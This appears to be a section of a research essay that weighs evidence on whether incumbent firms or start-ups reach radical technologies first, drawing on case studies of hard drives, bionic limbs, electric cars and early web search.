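Established firms could be slow to adopt a new technology because it would replace sales of their existing products, because they lack the ability, or because of inertia. To separate these causes, Igami studied the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch hard drives in desktop computers between 1981 and 1998, using annual trade reports that listed every manufacturer.

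1. Prices and sales show how readily buyers switched between the two sizes. From this, Igami estimated how much of a firm's old profit a new drive would destroy, and how much each additional competitor would reduce everyone's profit.
2. The dates on which firms adopted the new drive, stayed with the old one or quit show what they thought worthwhile. Igami worked backwards from those choices to the cost of adoption that would make them sensible, with one cost for incumbents and another for entrants.
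3. With the model complete, Igami reran the industry's history with one motive removed at a time.

The simulation removed the replacement loss by splitting each incumbent into a company that made old drives and a venture that could make new ones without considering the old company's sales. It removed pre-emption by having firms act as though their own decisions could not affect how many rivals they would face. It removed any difference in ability by giving incumbents and entrants the same cost of adoption.

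In the version published in 2017, Igami concludes that the replacement loss explains at least 57% of the gap between incumbents and entrants. Incumbents would have adopted the new drive even later without the other two forces, which were their lower adoption costs than entrants and their strong reasons to adopt before rivals did.

This is some evidence against the idea that incumbents fail mainly because their habits make them bad at new designs. In this industry, incumbents seem to have been able to make the new drive but reluctant to do so. However, an entrant's cost includes setting up in the industry, and in the 2013 draft Igami allows that entrants may still have been better at the innovation itself.

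The draft also shows how briefly pre-emption can work. An incumbent's estimated chance of adopting the 3.5-inch drive in a given year climbed to 37% by 1988, just before demand surged. It then fell to 1%, because about a dozen firms were already making the drives and another had little to gain by joining them.

Incumbents that are late on average can still sometimes be first. The first company to make 3.5-inch drives in volume, in 1983, was Rodime, a Scottish firm that had grown out of a factory for 5.25-inch drives. Igami treats it as an incumbent because it made both sizes. But it had been independent for only three years, so it must have had little profit from older products to protect. By contrast, Chandy and Tellis cite earlier work by Christensen in which an outsider began every change of disk size. Whether the first mover counts as an incumbent can therefore depend on how researchers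 classify a three-year-old company.

The entrants moved quickly, but most did not last. Of the ten making the new drives at the peak, three were left in 1998, while four of the seven incumbents making both sizes at their peak survived.

Josh Lerner's 1997 study of the industry, which drew on the same trade reports, found that firms behind the technological leader were more likely than the leader to improve their drives. This suggests that a small lead did not discourage rivals here, contrary to what some models of races predict. But firms that trail in technology are not necessarily new or poor, so his result is better evidence for innovation by trailing firms than for innovation by start-ups.

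None of this evidence shows whether money helped. Igami's model treats incumbents as identical to one another, and entrants likewise, except for random differences in cost within each group, so it doesn't distinguish a rich incumbent from a struggling one. It also assumes that firms correctly foresaw how demand and costs would develop. The 57% figure comes from one change of technology under those assumptions, and it would be a mistake to apply it to another industry.

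### How typical Christensen's cases are

Christensen went on to claim much more than entrants' success in disk drives. *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) quotes him as writing that entrants led the industry "in every instance of developing and adopting disruptive technologies". If people call a technology disruptive only after it has brought down the leading firms, this claim is nearly true by definition, and it gives forecasters no way to recognize such a technology in advance.

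Christensen responded to unfavorable statistics by arguing that the measures were too blunt and that careful case studies would support the theory. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a test of the theory against 77 cases from his own books, with at least one expert questioned on each. According to the experts, only seven cases fit every part of the theory. Of the 82 experts, 58% were academics and 14% were participants in the industries concerned (Entrepreneur & Innovation Exchange, 2017). Their judgments are open to hindsight bias, but Christensen had chosen these cases as illustrations, so one would expect them to fit better than most.

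Researchers still disagree about what the theory means. Konno (2026) examined 149 documents on it and saw a need to offer another definition.

Sood and Tellis avoided picking cases by studying all 36 competing technologies in seven markets. They treated technologies as separate if they relied on different scientific principles, as incandescent bulbs, fluorescent tubes and LEDs do in lighting. To avoid a circular definition, they classified each technology by its performance when it arrived. They called a technology a "lower attack" if it was worse than the leading one at the main thing customers wanted. Christensen expected entrants to win with this kind of technology.

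Entrants that began with a worse technology accounted for 8% of the cases in which a new technology overtook the old one in performance, and 25% of the cases in which a firm using the new technology overtook the market leader. Overall, Sood and Tellis found that incumbents were significantly more likely than entrants to cause such upsets. They also found that the initially inferior technologies were no cheaper than the old ones, contrary to the usual story.

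The 8% and 25% leave out any entrants that won with a technology that was better from the start. An upset also doesn't show which firm was first. Optel introduced the liquid-crystal display, but Samsung used it to overtake the market leaders.

### An industry in which someone counted the attempts

In *Creating Radical Technologies and Competencies*, Kim, Agarwal and Goldfarb (2026) searched patents, clinical trials, alliances and acquisitions for every firm that invested in bionic limbs between 1974 and 2018. Bionic limbs use motors, sensors and computer control instead of the cables, springs or hydraulics of older artificial limbs. The researchers found 111 firms, a count the other studies lack, and classified each by what it had done before.

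| | Makers of mechanical limbs | Start-ups | Firms from other industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested in the technology | 24 | 33 | 54 |
| Sold a complete bionic limb system | 10 (42%) | 3 (9%) | 2 (4%) |
| Sold any bionic product, including components | 12 (50%) | 7 (21%) | 2 (4%) |
| Ended up in another firm's hands | 3 (13%) | 11 (33%) | 1 (2%) |

Incumbents made up 22% of the investors but two-thirds of the firms that sold a complete system. In 1997, one of these incumbents, Ottobock, introduced the first prosthetic leg fully controlled by a microprocessor.

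The incumbents also had a great deal at stake, so this result does not clearly favor resources over stakes. Kim and colleagues report that 87% of them worked only in prosthetics and orthopedics, which left most of them with no other business to fall back on if bionic limbs replaced mechanical ones. They also knew how to fit a limb to a patient, a skill that was just as necessary with a new control system.

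The firms from other industries included Honda and Samsung, each far richer than any maker of artificial limbs. Both were interested in humanoid robots or devices that help people walk, and artificial limbs were at most a sideline. The insurer Liberty Mutual invested because better limbs might let injured workers return to their jobs instead of claiming disability payments. Several of these companies could have outspent the whole limb industry but didn't, so a resources rule that ranked firms by total wealth would have failed to predict what they did.

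Start-ups contributed more than their three complete systems suggest. Of the 33 start-ups, eleven supplied technology to other firms through alliances, and eleven were eventually bought by other firms. Hugh Herr, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had lost his legs to frostbite, licensed his laboratory's bionic knee to the incumbent Össur. He founded iWalk to develop a bionic ankle, partly because he was unhappy with how that transfer went. iWalk began selling the ankle in 2010, and another incumbent, Ottobock, bought the company in 2017.

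Kim and colleagues argue that earlier researchers made entrants look stronger by choosing industries that entrants had pioneered, and by starting their histories at the first sale, after many contenders had given up or been sold. However, they chose to study bionic limbs because it was puzzling that incumbents had won, so their case cannot show how often incumbents win in general. They also cite research on agricultural biotechnology, where incumbents made up almost half of the investors but firms from related industries took the lead. A group's share of the firms investing in a technology therefore seems to be a weak predictor of who will bring it to market.

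### A starting estimate for a forecaster

A forecaster who knows only which firms sell the old product could reasonably start by estimating that an incumbent will make the first sale of a radically new physical product about two times in three. This is a judgment between the 47% that Chandy and Tellis found for the whole period since 1850 and the 74% they found after the Second World War. It is closer to the postwar figure but stays below it because 23 innovations is a small sample and incumbents in disk drives were often late.

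The estimate applies to incumbents as a group. A single firm's odds also depend on how many firms of each kind are seriously competing, which is hard to know before the race is over.

Evidence about an incumbent's motives should change its estimated odds of coming first. The odds should rise if the firm is rich, believes its old product is doomed and has shown that it will damage its own sales. They should fall if the old product is still very profitable, the new one would directly replace it and no rival looks close. The studies do not show by how much. The bank survey found small effects on investment, and Igami's 57% is a share of a delay, which cannot be converted into a chance of winning.

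The estimate is also less reliable the further a race is from household appliances and office machines. The newest product in Chandy and Tellis's sample dates from 1998, and nearly all the products needed a factory and access to shops, which incumbents already had and software doesn't need. Six of the 64 innovations had no earlier product, so deciding who was an incumbent took judgment. For a technology with many uses, that judgment could determine whether the estimate favors incumbents or newcomers.

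Incumbents' frequent success does not show that money was the reason. After the war, large firms and incumbents each introduced 74% of the radical innovations, and they were often the same firms. Their success could have come from their budgets, their knowledge of the product or their relationships with customers.

Comparing start-ups with diversifying entrants would remove some of this confusion. The evidence is thin but leans towards start-ups. Among the household and office products, small and medium-sized entrants introduced 22 radical innovations and large entrants six, although many more small firms may have tried. In bionic limbs, where the number of attempts is known, 21% of start-ups brought something to market, against 4% of established firms from other industries. But many of those established firms were pursuing some other product, so the comparison is little guide to how a rich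 outsider performs when the new technology is its main goal.

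## Electric cars: General Motors, Nissan, Tesla and BYD

Electric cars were already common around 1900, so the modern race was to build one good enough to replace a petrol car. The race has at least three milestones.

| Milestone | First firm | Type of contender |
|---|---|---|
| A modern electric car from a major carmaker | General Motors (GM), with the EV1 in 1996 | Large incumbent |
| A highway car with lithium-ion batteries and a range above 200 miles | Tesla, with the Roadster in 2008 | Start-up |
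| A mass-market electric car | Nissan, with the Leaf in 2010 | Large incumbent |

Only a major carmaker could reach the first milestone, so it provides no comparison between start-ups and incumbents. It does show what a very rich firm did with a long lead.

The next table compares the main contenders shortly before the Roadster, the Leaf and Tesla's mass-market car, the Model 3, came out. Tesla's 2007 and 2009 figures come from its *Amendment No. 7 to Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2010), the prospectus for its first public share sale. Figures marked "about" are rounded.

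| | Research and development | Cash at year end | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM, 2007 | about $8 billion | about $25 billion | about 266,000 |
| Tesla, 2007 | $63 million | $17 million | a few hundred |
| Nissan, 2009 | about $4 billion | about $8 billion | about 150,000 |
| Tesla, 2009 | $19 million | $70 million | 646 (May 2010) |
| GM, 2016 | about $8 billion | about $13 billion | about 225,000 |
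| Tesla, 2016 | about $0.8 billion | about $3.4 billion | about 18,000 |

In 2007 GM spent about as much on research every three days as Tesla did all year. But most of GM's budget went on petrol cars, so each firm's spending on electric cars is a more useful comparison. GM says it spent more than $1 billion on the EV1. Tesla spent about $125 million on development and equipment before it delivered its first Roadster.

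### Why GM gave up its lead

GM showed a prototype of the EV1 in January 1990. Later that year, California ordered the seven largest carmakers to make 2% of their sales there emission-free by 1998, rising to 10% by 2003. GM began leasing the EV1 in December 1996 and had built 1,117 by the time it stopped production in 1999. The first version had a certified range of 79 miles, according to the Henry Ford museum's *General Motors' EV1*. GM refused to sell any of the cars, took them back as the leases ended, and crushed most of them.

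GM spokesman Barthmuss gave the company's reasons in *Who Ignored the Facts About the Electric Car?* (2006). He wrote that GM had leased only 800 cars in four years despite heavy spending on marketing, and that of 5,000 people on a waiting list, only 50 leased one. He also said that suppliers had stopped making parts, so GM could no longer promise to keep the cars safe. A former manager on the program added a legal reason in Autoblog's *At Witz' End* (2008). He wrote that state laws require a carmaker to support the cars it sells for decades, and that aging batteries of more than 300 volts were a serious liability. He also thought it absurd to think that GM would spend a billion dollars on a car it wanted to fail.

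Critics believe GM wanted to be rid of the car. Some suspect it was protecting its sales of spare parts, and others blame the oil industry. Their better evidence concerns demand. GM screened its customers and at first offered the car only in California and Arizona, so 800 leases is a poor measure of how many people wanted one. In 2002, 58 drivers sent GM deposits and offered to pay for all repairs if they could keep their cars, but GM returned the checks. Carmakers were also lobbying California to drop its rule on the grounds that few people would buy electric cars, which gave them a reason not to look too hard for buyers.

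GM lost money on every EV1, which is enough to explain why it stopped making the car. A start-up with no petrol cars to protect would have lost money on it too, so the cancellation is weak evidence for the replacement effect.

GM's long absence from electric cars afterwards is better evidence. Barthmuss wrote that the EV1's engineers had moved on to hybrids and hydrogen fuel cells, and that no other major carmaker was making a purely electric car for public roads. Economic theory predicts that an incumbent in that position, with a profitable old product and no rival in sight, will hold back. GM did not sell another purely electric car until 2013, according to The Autopian's *GM President Admits Canceling The EV1 Was A Bad Idea*. That president, Mark Reuss, agreed with the company's critics only once electric cars were clearly going to matter.

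GM did react when a rival appeared. Bob Lutz, then its vice chairman, said Tesla's announcement of the Roadster helped him win the internal argument for the Chevrolet Volt, a plug-in hybrid that GM launched in 2010. That looks like pre-emption, although by then GM had lost most of its head start.

### Batteries from the laptop industry

Martin Eberhard and Marc Tarpenning founded Tesla in July 2003, the year GM closed the EV1 program. Elon Musk became its main investor some months later. AC Propulsion, a tiny Californian firm, had already put laptop batteries into an electric sports car, the tzero, but built only three. Its engineer Alan Cocconi had earlier designed the electronics that drove GM's prototype, so some of the work GM paid for probably helped the newcomers.

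Tesla's crucial choice was to build a large battery from about 6,800 cells of a type common in laptops, each slightly bigger than an AA battery. Berdichevsky, Kelty and colleagues (2006) explained the company's reasoning in *The Tesla Roadster Battery System*.

The lithium-ion cells in Tesla's Roadster stored far more energy per kilogram than the older types of cell in General Motors' EV1. The EV1's first battery weighed 533 kilograms and held 16.5 kilowatt-hours, while the Roadster's weighed about 450 kilograms and held 53, which gave the car an official range of 236 miles. Berdichevsky and colleagues estimated that a nickel-metal hydride battery, the type in later EV1s, would have needed to weigh more than a metric ton to match that range.

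Manufacturers were already making billions of these cells a year for electronics, and competition had pushed the price down while the cells improved. Tesla could buy them without paying for a cell factory or the 15 years of research behind them. In its prospectus, Tesla said its battery pack was probably the cheapest available per kilowatt-hour, though it had an incentive to say so because it was selling shares. The car still cost $109,000 before a tax credit.

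Laptop cells sometimes overheat and burn, and a pack with thousands of them is more likely to have one fail. But a small cell contains little energy, so its failure does less damage if the fire doesn't spread. Tesla gave every cell two fuses, which cut it off from the others in a short circuit, and ran cooling fluid through the pack. Small cells are also easier to cool because they have more surface area relative to their volume. Seven thousand of them have about 27 square meters of surface, whereas 20 large cells with the same total volume would have 3.5.

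Small cells were one of several options. Nissan used 192 large flat cells in the first Leaf, and BYD now builds cars around its own long, thin cells. But small cells suited a firm with little money, because another industry had already paid for the hardest part. Predicting from resources would have overestimated GM's advantage. GM could have bought the same cells, but its billions did not help while it wasn't trying.

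### How Tesla nearly ran out of money

Tesla delivered its first Roadsters in early 2008, reaching the milestone mainly on venture capital. Investors had put about $101 million into its preferred shares by the end of 2007. Even after getting there first, Tesla lost $83 million in 2008 and ended the year with $9.3 million in cash, enough to cover about six weeks of losses at that rate.

Tesla gave no hint of this when it announced that existing investors would lend it $40 million, a sum Musk called "significantly more than we need." CleanTechnica's *Tesla's Wild Ride* (2020) reprints posts from twelve years later in which he said the deal had closed at 6 p.m. on Christmas Eve, the last possible hour, with Tesla three days from bankruptcy. He said he had put in his last money while expecting the company to fail anyway. Musk had a motive for each version, first to reassure customers and later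 to tell a story of narrow escape. Tesla's financial accounts support the later version, since its short-term debts and obligations exceeded its short-term assets by $57 million at the end of 2008.

Musk's willingness to risk everything helped bring in other investors. An interviewer in STVP's *Overcoming Setbacks and Saving Tesla* (2024), a Stanford transcript, recalled that Musk offered to cover the whole funding round when nobody else would, and that the other investors then joined. This is perhaps the clearest case of stakes producing resources, but an equally determined founder without Musk's fortune could not have made the offer.

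The $40 million bought only a few months. The rest of the rescue came from outside:

- In May 2009 the German carmaker Daimler paid $50 million for a stake of about 10%. Musk later said in Autoblog's *Elon Musk the credit for saving Tesla should go to Daimler* (2012) that this investment "saved Tesla." Daimler was also a customer for Tesla's batteries, and payments for development work covered a further $23 million of Tesla's research costs that year.
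- In June 2009 the US Energy Department approved a loan of $465 million, which Tesla signed for in January 2010. The loan was for factories and for the next car, the Model S, and Tesla had drawn only $45 million of it by mid-June 2010.
- In the summer of 2010 the share sale raised about $184 million after costs, as Tesla (2010) reported, and Toyota bought another $50 million of shares.

California's rule also helped Tesla. Carmakers that sold too few clean cars could buy credits from those with a surplus, and Tesla earned $8.2 million from such credits in 2009, the year it agreed to supply them to Honda. So three incumbents and two governments helped keep the start-up going. Daimler and Toyota got access to Tesla's technology without developing it, much as theory predicts for an incumbent that would rather buy a technology than race to develop it first.

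Stakes and a modest amount of venture capital were enough to reach the second milestone. They were not enough to survive until the third.

### The start-ups that failed

Other electric-car start-ups had as much to lose as Tesla, and several had at least as much money. Three of the best known failed in 2013. The sums below are approximate, except for Tesla's.

| Start-up | Money from investors | Product | Outcome |
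|---|---|---|---|
| Better Place | $850 million | Stations that swapped an empty battery for a full one, for cars made by Renault | Fewer than 1,500 cars on the road |
| Fisker Automotive | More than $1 billion | The Karma, a luxury plug-in hybrid | Roughly 2,000 cars sold |
| Coda | $300 million | An electric sedan based on a Chinese petrol car | About 100 cars sold |
| Tesla | $325 million before its public share sale | The Roadster | About 2,500 cars sold, and the company survived |

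Fisker is the closest comparison to Tesla. It also won an Energy Department loan, of $529 million, but the department stopped paying after $192 million because Fisker had missed its targets. Fisker failed despite support from the same program, so the loan alone doesn't explain why Tesla survived.

The amount of private money a company raised doesn't predict who reached the frontier first either. Better Place raised more than twice as much as Tesla and spent it on a network that was useful only if carmakers adopted its batteries, and almost none did. Coda had about as much money as Tesla but sold a plain car with a short range at a high price. Tesla started with a sports car, whose buyers would pay a high price for something new.

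The table includes only the four electric-car start-ups that people remember, so the true success rate was probably well below one in four.

### Which established carmakers moved first

Nissan launched the Leaf in December 2010 for about $33,000, with an official range of 73 miles. Mitsubishi had begun selling a smaller electric car, the i-MiEV, to the Japanese public that April, and could fairly claim to have been first. But the Leaf has the better claim to being the first mass-market electric car, because Nissan designed it as a family car and prepared to build hundreds of thousands of them.

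Neither firm was the richest carmaker, which fits the main study of the question. Wesseling, Niesten and colleagues (2015), in *Business Strategies of Incumbents in the Market for Electric Vehicles*, compared the 15 carmakers that produced more than a million cars in 2011 to see whether two factors predicted a firm's sales of electric cars.

1. The first was its incentive to change, which they measured by how low its profits were, since low profits mean a small replacement loss.
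2. The second was its readiness, which they measured by combining 7,611 patent applications, 171 partnerships and 126 prototypes into a single score.

Three firms, Nissan, Renault and Mitsubishi, had both below-average profits and above-average readiness. Between 2007 and 2011 they averaged about 4,200 electric cars a year each, against about 520 for the other twelve. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. Neither low profits nor readiness made a significant difference on its own. Toyota, Volkswagen and GM were also ready but had high profits by this measure, and they sold no purely electric cars in those years.

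The study also tested the effect of California's rule. In the 1990s, the six firms fully subject to it developed more electric-car technology than the rest but did not sell significantly more electric cars. So regulation could make incumbents develop the technology without making them want to sell the cars.

These results support the idea that existing profits hold incumbents back, but the evidence is thin. Renault and Nissan were partners that planned their electric cars together, so the three leaders amount to about two independent decisions. Net income is also a crude measure of what a firm stands to lose. It put GM among the most profitable carmakers in a period when GM went bankrupt, probably because its accounts recorded the debts wiped out in bankruptcy as a gain. The result also seems to conflict with the finding by Chandy and colleagues that wealthier firms invest more in new technology.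 Both findings may be true if money helps mainly when the old business is already in doubt.

### From the Leaf to the Model 3 and BYD

The Leaf was too limited to replace most families' only car. If the milestone is an affordable car that can travel 200 miles on one charge, GM reached it first, with the Chevrolet Bolt in December 2016. Tesla began delivering the Model 3 seven months later. Once again, GM was first with a product that another firm made a success. In 2021 the Model 3 became the first electric car to reach a million sales.

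By the time it launched the Model 3, Tesla was no longer poor, but it was still taking larger risks than its rivals. Musk has said that the company came within about a month of bankruptcy while it struggled to increase Model 3 production between 2017 and 2019. GM could treat the Bolt as a modest addition to its range, whereas Tesla had staked the company on the Model 3 and built factories to produce it in large numbers. That commitment probably did more for Tesla's lead in sales than a few months' difference in launch dates could have.

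Tesla has since lost that lead to BYD, a Chinese firm. In 2025 BYD sold about 2.26 million purely electric cars and Tesla about 1.64 million. Tesla retook the lead in the first quarter of 2026, after China ended a tax exemption for buyers of electric cars and BYD's sales at home fell. In the second quarter BYD delivered 557,090 and Tesla 480,126 (Lye, 2026, *BYD sold more EVs globally than Tesla in Q2 2026*). By October BYD was heading for a second year in first place, even though Tesla was on course to beat its 2023 record (El Español, 2026, *BYD afianza su dominio frente a Tesla*).

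BYD sold 1.32 million vehicles, including plug-in hybrids, from July to September 2026. That made it the world's fourth-largest carmaker, ahead of GM, according to Nikkei figures in 芯智讯's *比亚迪跃居全球第四！* (2026).

Whether this counts as a win for an entrant depends on when the race began. BYD started making rechargeable batteries in 1995 and bought a small carmaker in 2003, so it was an entrant when GM launched the EV1. But by the time of the Leaf it was selling several hundred thousand petrol cars a year, which makes it an incumbent in the mass-market stage.

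BYD is better described as a "diversifying entrant", although it was never as rich in its first industry as that label usually implies. Its main advantage came from batteries, the most expensive part of an electric car, and it had been making petrol cars for only a few years. In 2022 it stopped making cars that run only on petrol. BYD did not reach any of the three milestones first, so its success supports the resources rule only if the race is for scale. Even then, it got ahead by having the right kind of resources, since GM, Toyota and Volkswagen all had far more money when BYD began making cars.

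## Web search: AltaVista, Yahoo, Google and Microsoft

A search engine copies web pages, indexes the words on them and decides which matching pages to show first. In the 1990s companies raced to build a fast index covering much of the web and a ranking good enough to make people abandon other engines. Digital Equipment Corporation, a very large computer maker, reached the first milestone in December 1995 with AltaVista. Google, which two Stanford University students founded in September 1998, reached the second. June 2000 is a convenient date for the second milestone because Yahoo, one of the most visited sites on the web, made Google its search provider that month. According to Fortune (2018), the arrangement lasted until 2004.

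### An index that advertised a computer chip

Digital had grown rich selling minicomputers, which personal computers were making obsolete. It did not sell web search, so it was a diversifying entrant, though it was struggling.

Levy's *In the Plex*, a journalist's history of Google, credits AltaVista's reach to Louis Monier, a researcher at Digital Equipment Corporation's laboratory in California. Websites took about four seconds to answer a request, so collecting 16 million pages one at a time would have taken two years. Monier's program requested a thousand pages at once. Digital's launch announcement, *Digital Develops Internet's First 'Super Spider'* (1995), gave its top speed as 2.5 million pages a day. Reuters (1995) reported that the index covered 16.5 million of the web's 30 million or more pages. The largest rival indexes covered about a million.

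Monier's managers saw no way to make money from search. They agreed to open AltaVista to the public because it would show off Digital's new Alpha processor. Search Engine Watch's *Happy Belated Birthday to AltaVista* (2004) reprints a newspaper report in which a Digital manager said, days after the launch, that the company would decide later whether to charge users or sell advertising.

Start-ups such as Excite and Lycos depended on search but still came behind Digital, which barely cared about it. This favors resources over stakes, but Digital's cash probably mattered less than one good researcher and the very fast computers the company already made. Monier had begun work on AltaVista only that summer.

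### How links can rank pages

AltaVista ranked pages by the words on them. In one comparison by Google's founders, its top result for "university" was the Oregon Center for Optics. Site owners cheated by repeating popular words in invisible text.

The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, treated a link as a kind of citation. Their method, PageRank, gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. Because the scores depend on one another, PageRank finds them by repeated calculation.

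Suppose the web has three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Each page starts with a third of the total score and, in every round, divides its score equally among the pages it links to.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Eventually | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

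A's score is twice B's because A receives all of C's score, while B receives only half of A's. A simple count would rank A and B equally, since each has one incoming link.

*The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) compares the calculation to a person clicking links at random, where a page's score is the share of time the person spends there. In the full method, the person also jumps to a random page now and then, because otherwise a few pages that link only to one another could end up with the whole score. With a 15% chance of a jump at each step, the three scores become 0.39, 0.21 and 0.40.

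Google combined this score with the words on each page and the words that other sites used when linking to it. A search for "Bill Clinton" therefore returned the White House site, which other engines left out. The growth of the web also helped Google, because new pages brought more links it could use, while engines that relied on words alone had more junk to sort through.

### The same idea at IBM, Dow Jones and Digital

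In the summer of 1996 Jon Kleinberg, a young computer scientist, began a year at IBM's Almaden research center, near Stanford. By December he had his own link-based method. It distinguishes "authorities", the pages people want when they search for a subject, from "hubs", pages that collect good links about it. A page's authority score is the sum of the hub scores of the pages that link to it, and its hub score is the sum of the authority scores of the pages it links to. As with PageRank, the computer repeats the calculation until the scores settle.

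Kleinberg took 200 results from AltaVista, added the pages linked to them, and ranked that collection. Not having to index the web himself saved him months of preparation, but he had to repeat this process for each query, whereas Google could calculate its scores once and reuse them.

IBM liked the project, and Levy reports that by February 1997 vice presidents were "trooping through Almaden" to see demonstrations. But they could not see what a project about web links would do for a $70 billion business, and Kleinberg left for a professorship at Cornell. IBM researchers continued the work as the Clever project. *A Clever New Way to Search?* (Kriz, November 1998) reported that IBM hoped existing search engines would adopt it. IBM discussed a spin-off but never created one. *Search pioneers join Yahoo!* (The Register, 2005) describes members of the team eventually leaving for Yahoo.

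The two efforts were similar in size. *Hypersearching the Web* lists eight members of IBM's Clever project, and Google had eight employees in February 1999. But Google's eight were building a public search engine, which nobody at IBM was assigned to do.

IBM had no search business to protect, so the replacement effect cannot explain its inaction. Search mattered too little to the company. Steve Mills, who ran its software business, said 14 years after the decision that IBM knew how to do what Google did but saw no sense in spending "a massive amount of money" on crawling the web (Taft (2011), in *IBM*). Google's lead was huge by then, so this may not have been IBM's original reason.

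The comparison with IBM is imperfect because Kleinberg wanted to be a professor and his method was not a finished product. But other large companies passed up the idea too. Robin Li, an engineer at a division of Dow Jones, thought of ranking pages by links in April 1996 and had to write his own patent application before the company took an interest. The company then did nothing with his system. At Digital, Jeffrey Dean and Krishna Bharat were each exploring links as a guide to useful pages. AltaVista also had the necessary data, and its launch announcement advertised that users could count the links from other sites to their own page.

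### What the contenders could spend

The table compares the contenders around the time Google started. The figures for Google's funding and staff come from the company's own history, Google (2006). Those for Yahoo's revenue and development budget come from accounts Yahoo published at the time. The figure for Excite's revenue comes from Today I Found Out's *Excite Had a Chance to Buy Google for $750K, But Turned It Down* (2013). Figures marked "about" are rounded.

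| | Money | People | Dependence on search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 1998–2000 | Almost $1 million in 1998, $25 million more in 1999 | 3 at first, about 60 in 2000 | Total |
| Excite, 1998 | More than $150 million in revenue | Hundreds of engineers | Falling as it added other services |
| Yahoo, first nine months of 1998 | $125 million in revenue, $14.8 million spent on product development | About 800 | Low |
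| Digital, 1997 | About $13 billion in revenue, $1 billion spent on research | About 55,000 | Almost none |
| Microsoft, year to June 1999 | About $3 billion spent on research | About 31,000 | Almost none |

By the end of 1999, investors had put a total of less than 1% of Microsoft's annual research budget into Google. Google earned only $220,000 that year, according to socalTECH (2004), so it depended on investors' money.

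It could do so partly because Stanford had paid for the early stages. The work began in a project funded by the National Science Foundation, and at times the search engine used half the university's internet capacity. Page and Brin borrowed computers from other researchers and bought 120 refurbished disk drives at a tenth of their original price.

A small firm could afford to rank the web well, so larger budgets gave rivals little advantage. Skilled people were scarcer than money. Urs Hölzle, a professor who rewrote much of Google's early code, was attracted by computing problems that had previously arisen only in very large systems. Dean left Digital, tried another start-up, and was so keen to join Google that he worked there in the evenings before his official start. Bharat followed. They seem to have been drawn more by interesting work and able colleagues than by devotion to Google's declared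 mission of organizing the world's information. Hölzle at first only took leave from his university, so he had not staked his whole career on Google.

### The deals that Excite and Yahoo turned down

Page and Brin initially wanted to finish their doctorates and license their search technology, not to beat the established search companies.

Levy describes emails from January 1997, before Google was a company, in which Page proposed that Excite license his search technology and employ him for seven months to install it. The package would have cost $1.6 million in cash and shares. Vinod Khosla, an investor in Excite, suggested $750,000. The popular version of the story, which Weintraub (2010) repeats in *Excite passed up buying Google for $750,000 in 1999*, is instead that Excite rejected the whole company at that price.

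Two participants disagree about why the deal failed. Scott Hassan, who had written much of the early software, told Levy that Excite's chief executive, George Bell, was upset because the results were so good that visitors would find what they wanted and leave. Hassan said Bell wanted a search engine only 80% as good as the others. Google's corporate history attributes a similar remark to the unnamed head of a portal, although this may be the same anecdote.

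Bell called this account "baloney" in an interview with the Internet History Podcast. He remembered weeks of tests in which the two engines' results hardly differed. He said he did not go ahead because Page demanded that Excite replace all its own search technology, which Bell feared would demoralize its engineers. Bell has an obvious reason to prefer this version. He also placed the talks in about 1998 and recalled that Khosla's firm was then thinking of investing in Google, which it did in 1999. There may have been two negotiations that people later remembered as one.

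Page's price was low even if his sales pitch was too optimistic. He predicted that better search would increase Excite's traffic by 10% and its revenue by $47 million a year. The revenue figure would be right only if Excite earned about $470 million a year. At its actual 1998 revenue, 10% more traffic would have brought in around $15 million a year, about nine times the cost of the whole package.

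Paul Graham, a programmer who worked at Yahoo, recalls in *What Happened to Yahoo* (2010) that in late 1998 or early 1999 he told its co-founder David Filo to buy Google, because most of Yahoo's programmers were using it. Filo replied that search was only 6% of Yahoo's traffic and not worth worrying about. According to Google's history, Filo had earlier praised Page and Brin's technology and encouraged them to start a company themselves.

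Page and Brin started a company after failing to find a buyer. Hassan had urged them to start one in early 1997 and left the project when they refused. Google's total dependence on search therefore resulted partly from other firms' lack of interest. If Excite had paid the $1.6 million, an established company might have reached the second milestone first. Economists have puzzled over why start-ups compete instead of selling, and in this case the reason was that the incumbents did not think the technology was worth much.

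### Did the portals want people to stay?

By 1998 most search companies were becoming portals, sites that also offered news, email and shopping. They sold advertisements on every page, so they earned more from visitors who stayed than from those who found an answer and left. In its annual report, *Form 10-K* (1999), Yahoo described its site as "the only place anyone has to go" and reported that almost all its revenue came from advertising. In the first nine months of 1998 it spent $59 million on sales and marketing, four times its product development budget.

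This explanation could mean that portals resisted good search because it would drive away paying visitors, a replacement loss, or that they neglected search because it brought in little money. The evidence for neglect is stronger. Yahoo was already buying its web-wide results from Inktomi when it switched to Google in 2000, and it still depended on advertising. It probably would not have paid for better results if it had expected them to drive visitors away.

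Graham thinks the easy money hurt Yahoo mostly by hiding how much search was worth. Advertisers were overpaying for banners, so Yahoo had no reason to study which visitors were most likely to buy something. He admits that he didn't understand the value of search traffic then either. He also blames Yahoo for calling itself a media company and hiring mediocre programmers. He was writing 12 years later, and he is not a neutral witness, because Yahoo had shown little interest in his technology for ranking shopping results.

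AltaVista, by contrast, changed owners twice. Compaq acquired it by buying Digital in 1998, then sold control to CMGI, an internet investment company, the next year. Monier left in 1998, and AltaVista became a portal too. This turmoil helps explain why AltaVista failed to catch up with Google, but it explains less well why AltaVista had ignored links since 1995. However, Simple Programmer's *History of the Internet* reports that one of AltaVista's designers wanted Page and Brin's method and that Digital, with the Compaq merger pending, was not interested.

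Google's better results are enough to explain why users switched, but not why richer firms with access to the same idea failed to produce them. The portals' incentives explain only some of these failures, since IBM and Dow Jones did not run portals.

The portals also show that a high survival stake can pull a firm away from the frontier. Excite and Infoseek started as search companies and had little other business. They needed revenue and investors' approval, and in 1998 becoming a portal offered both. Infoseek had hired Li, but it became part of Disney's portal. Excite merged with the internet provider @Home in a deal worth about $7 billion, and the merged company was bankrupt by 2001.

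### What Microsoft's money bought

Microsoft relied on other companies for web search in the 1990s and launched its own index in early 2005, more than six years after Google's founding. Its effort is therefore evidence about whether a firm can use money to overtake a leader, not about whether money helps a firm reach the frontier first.

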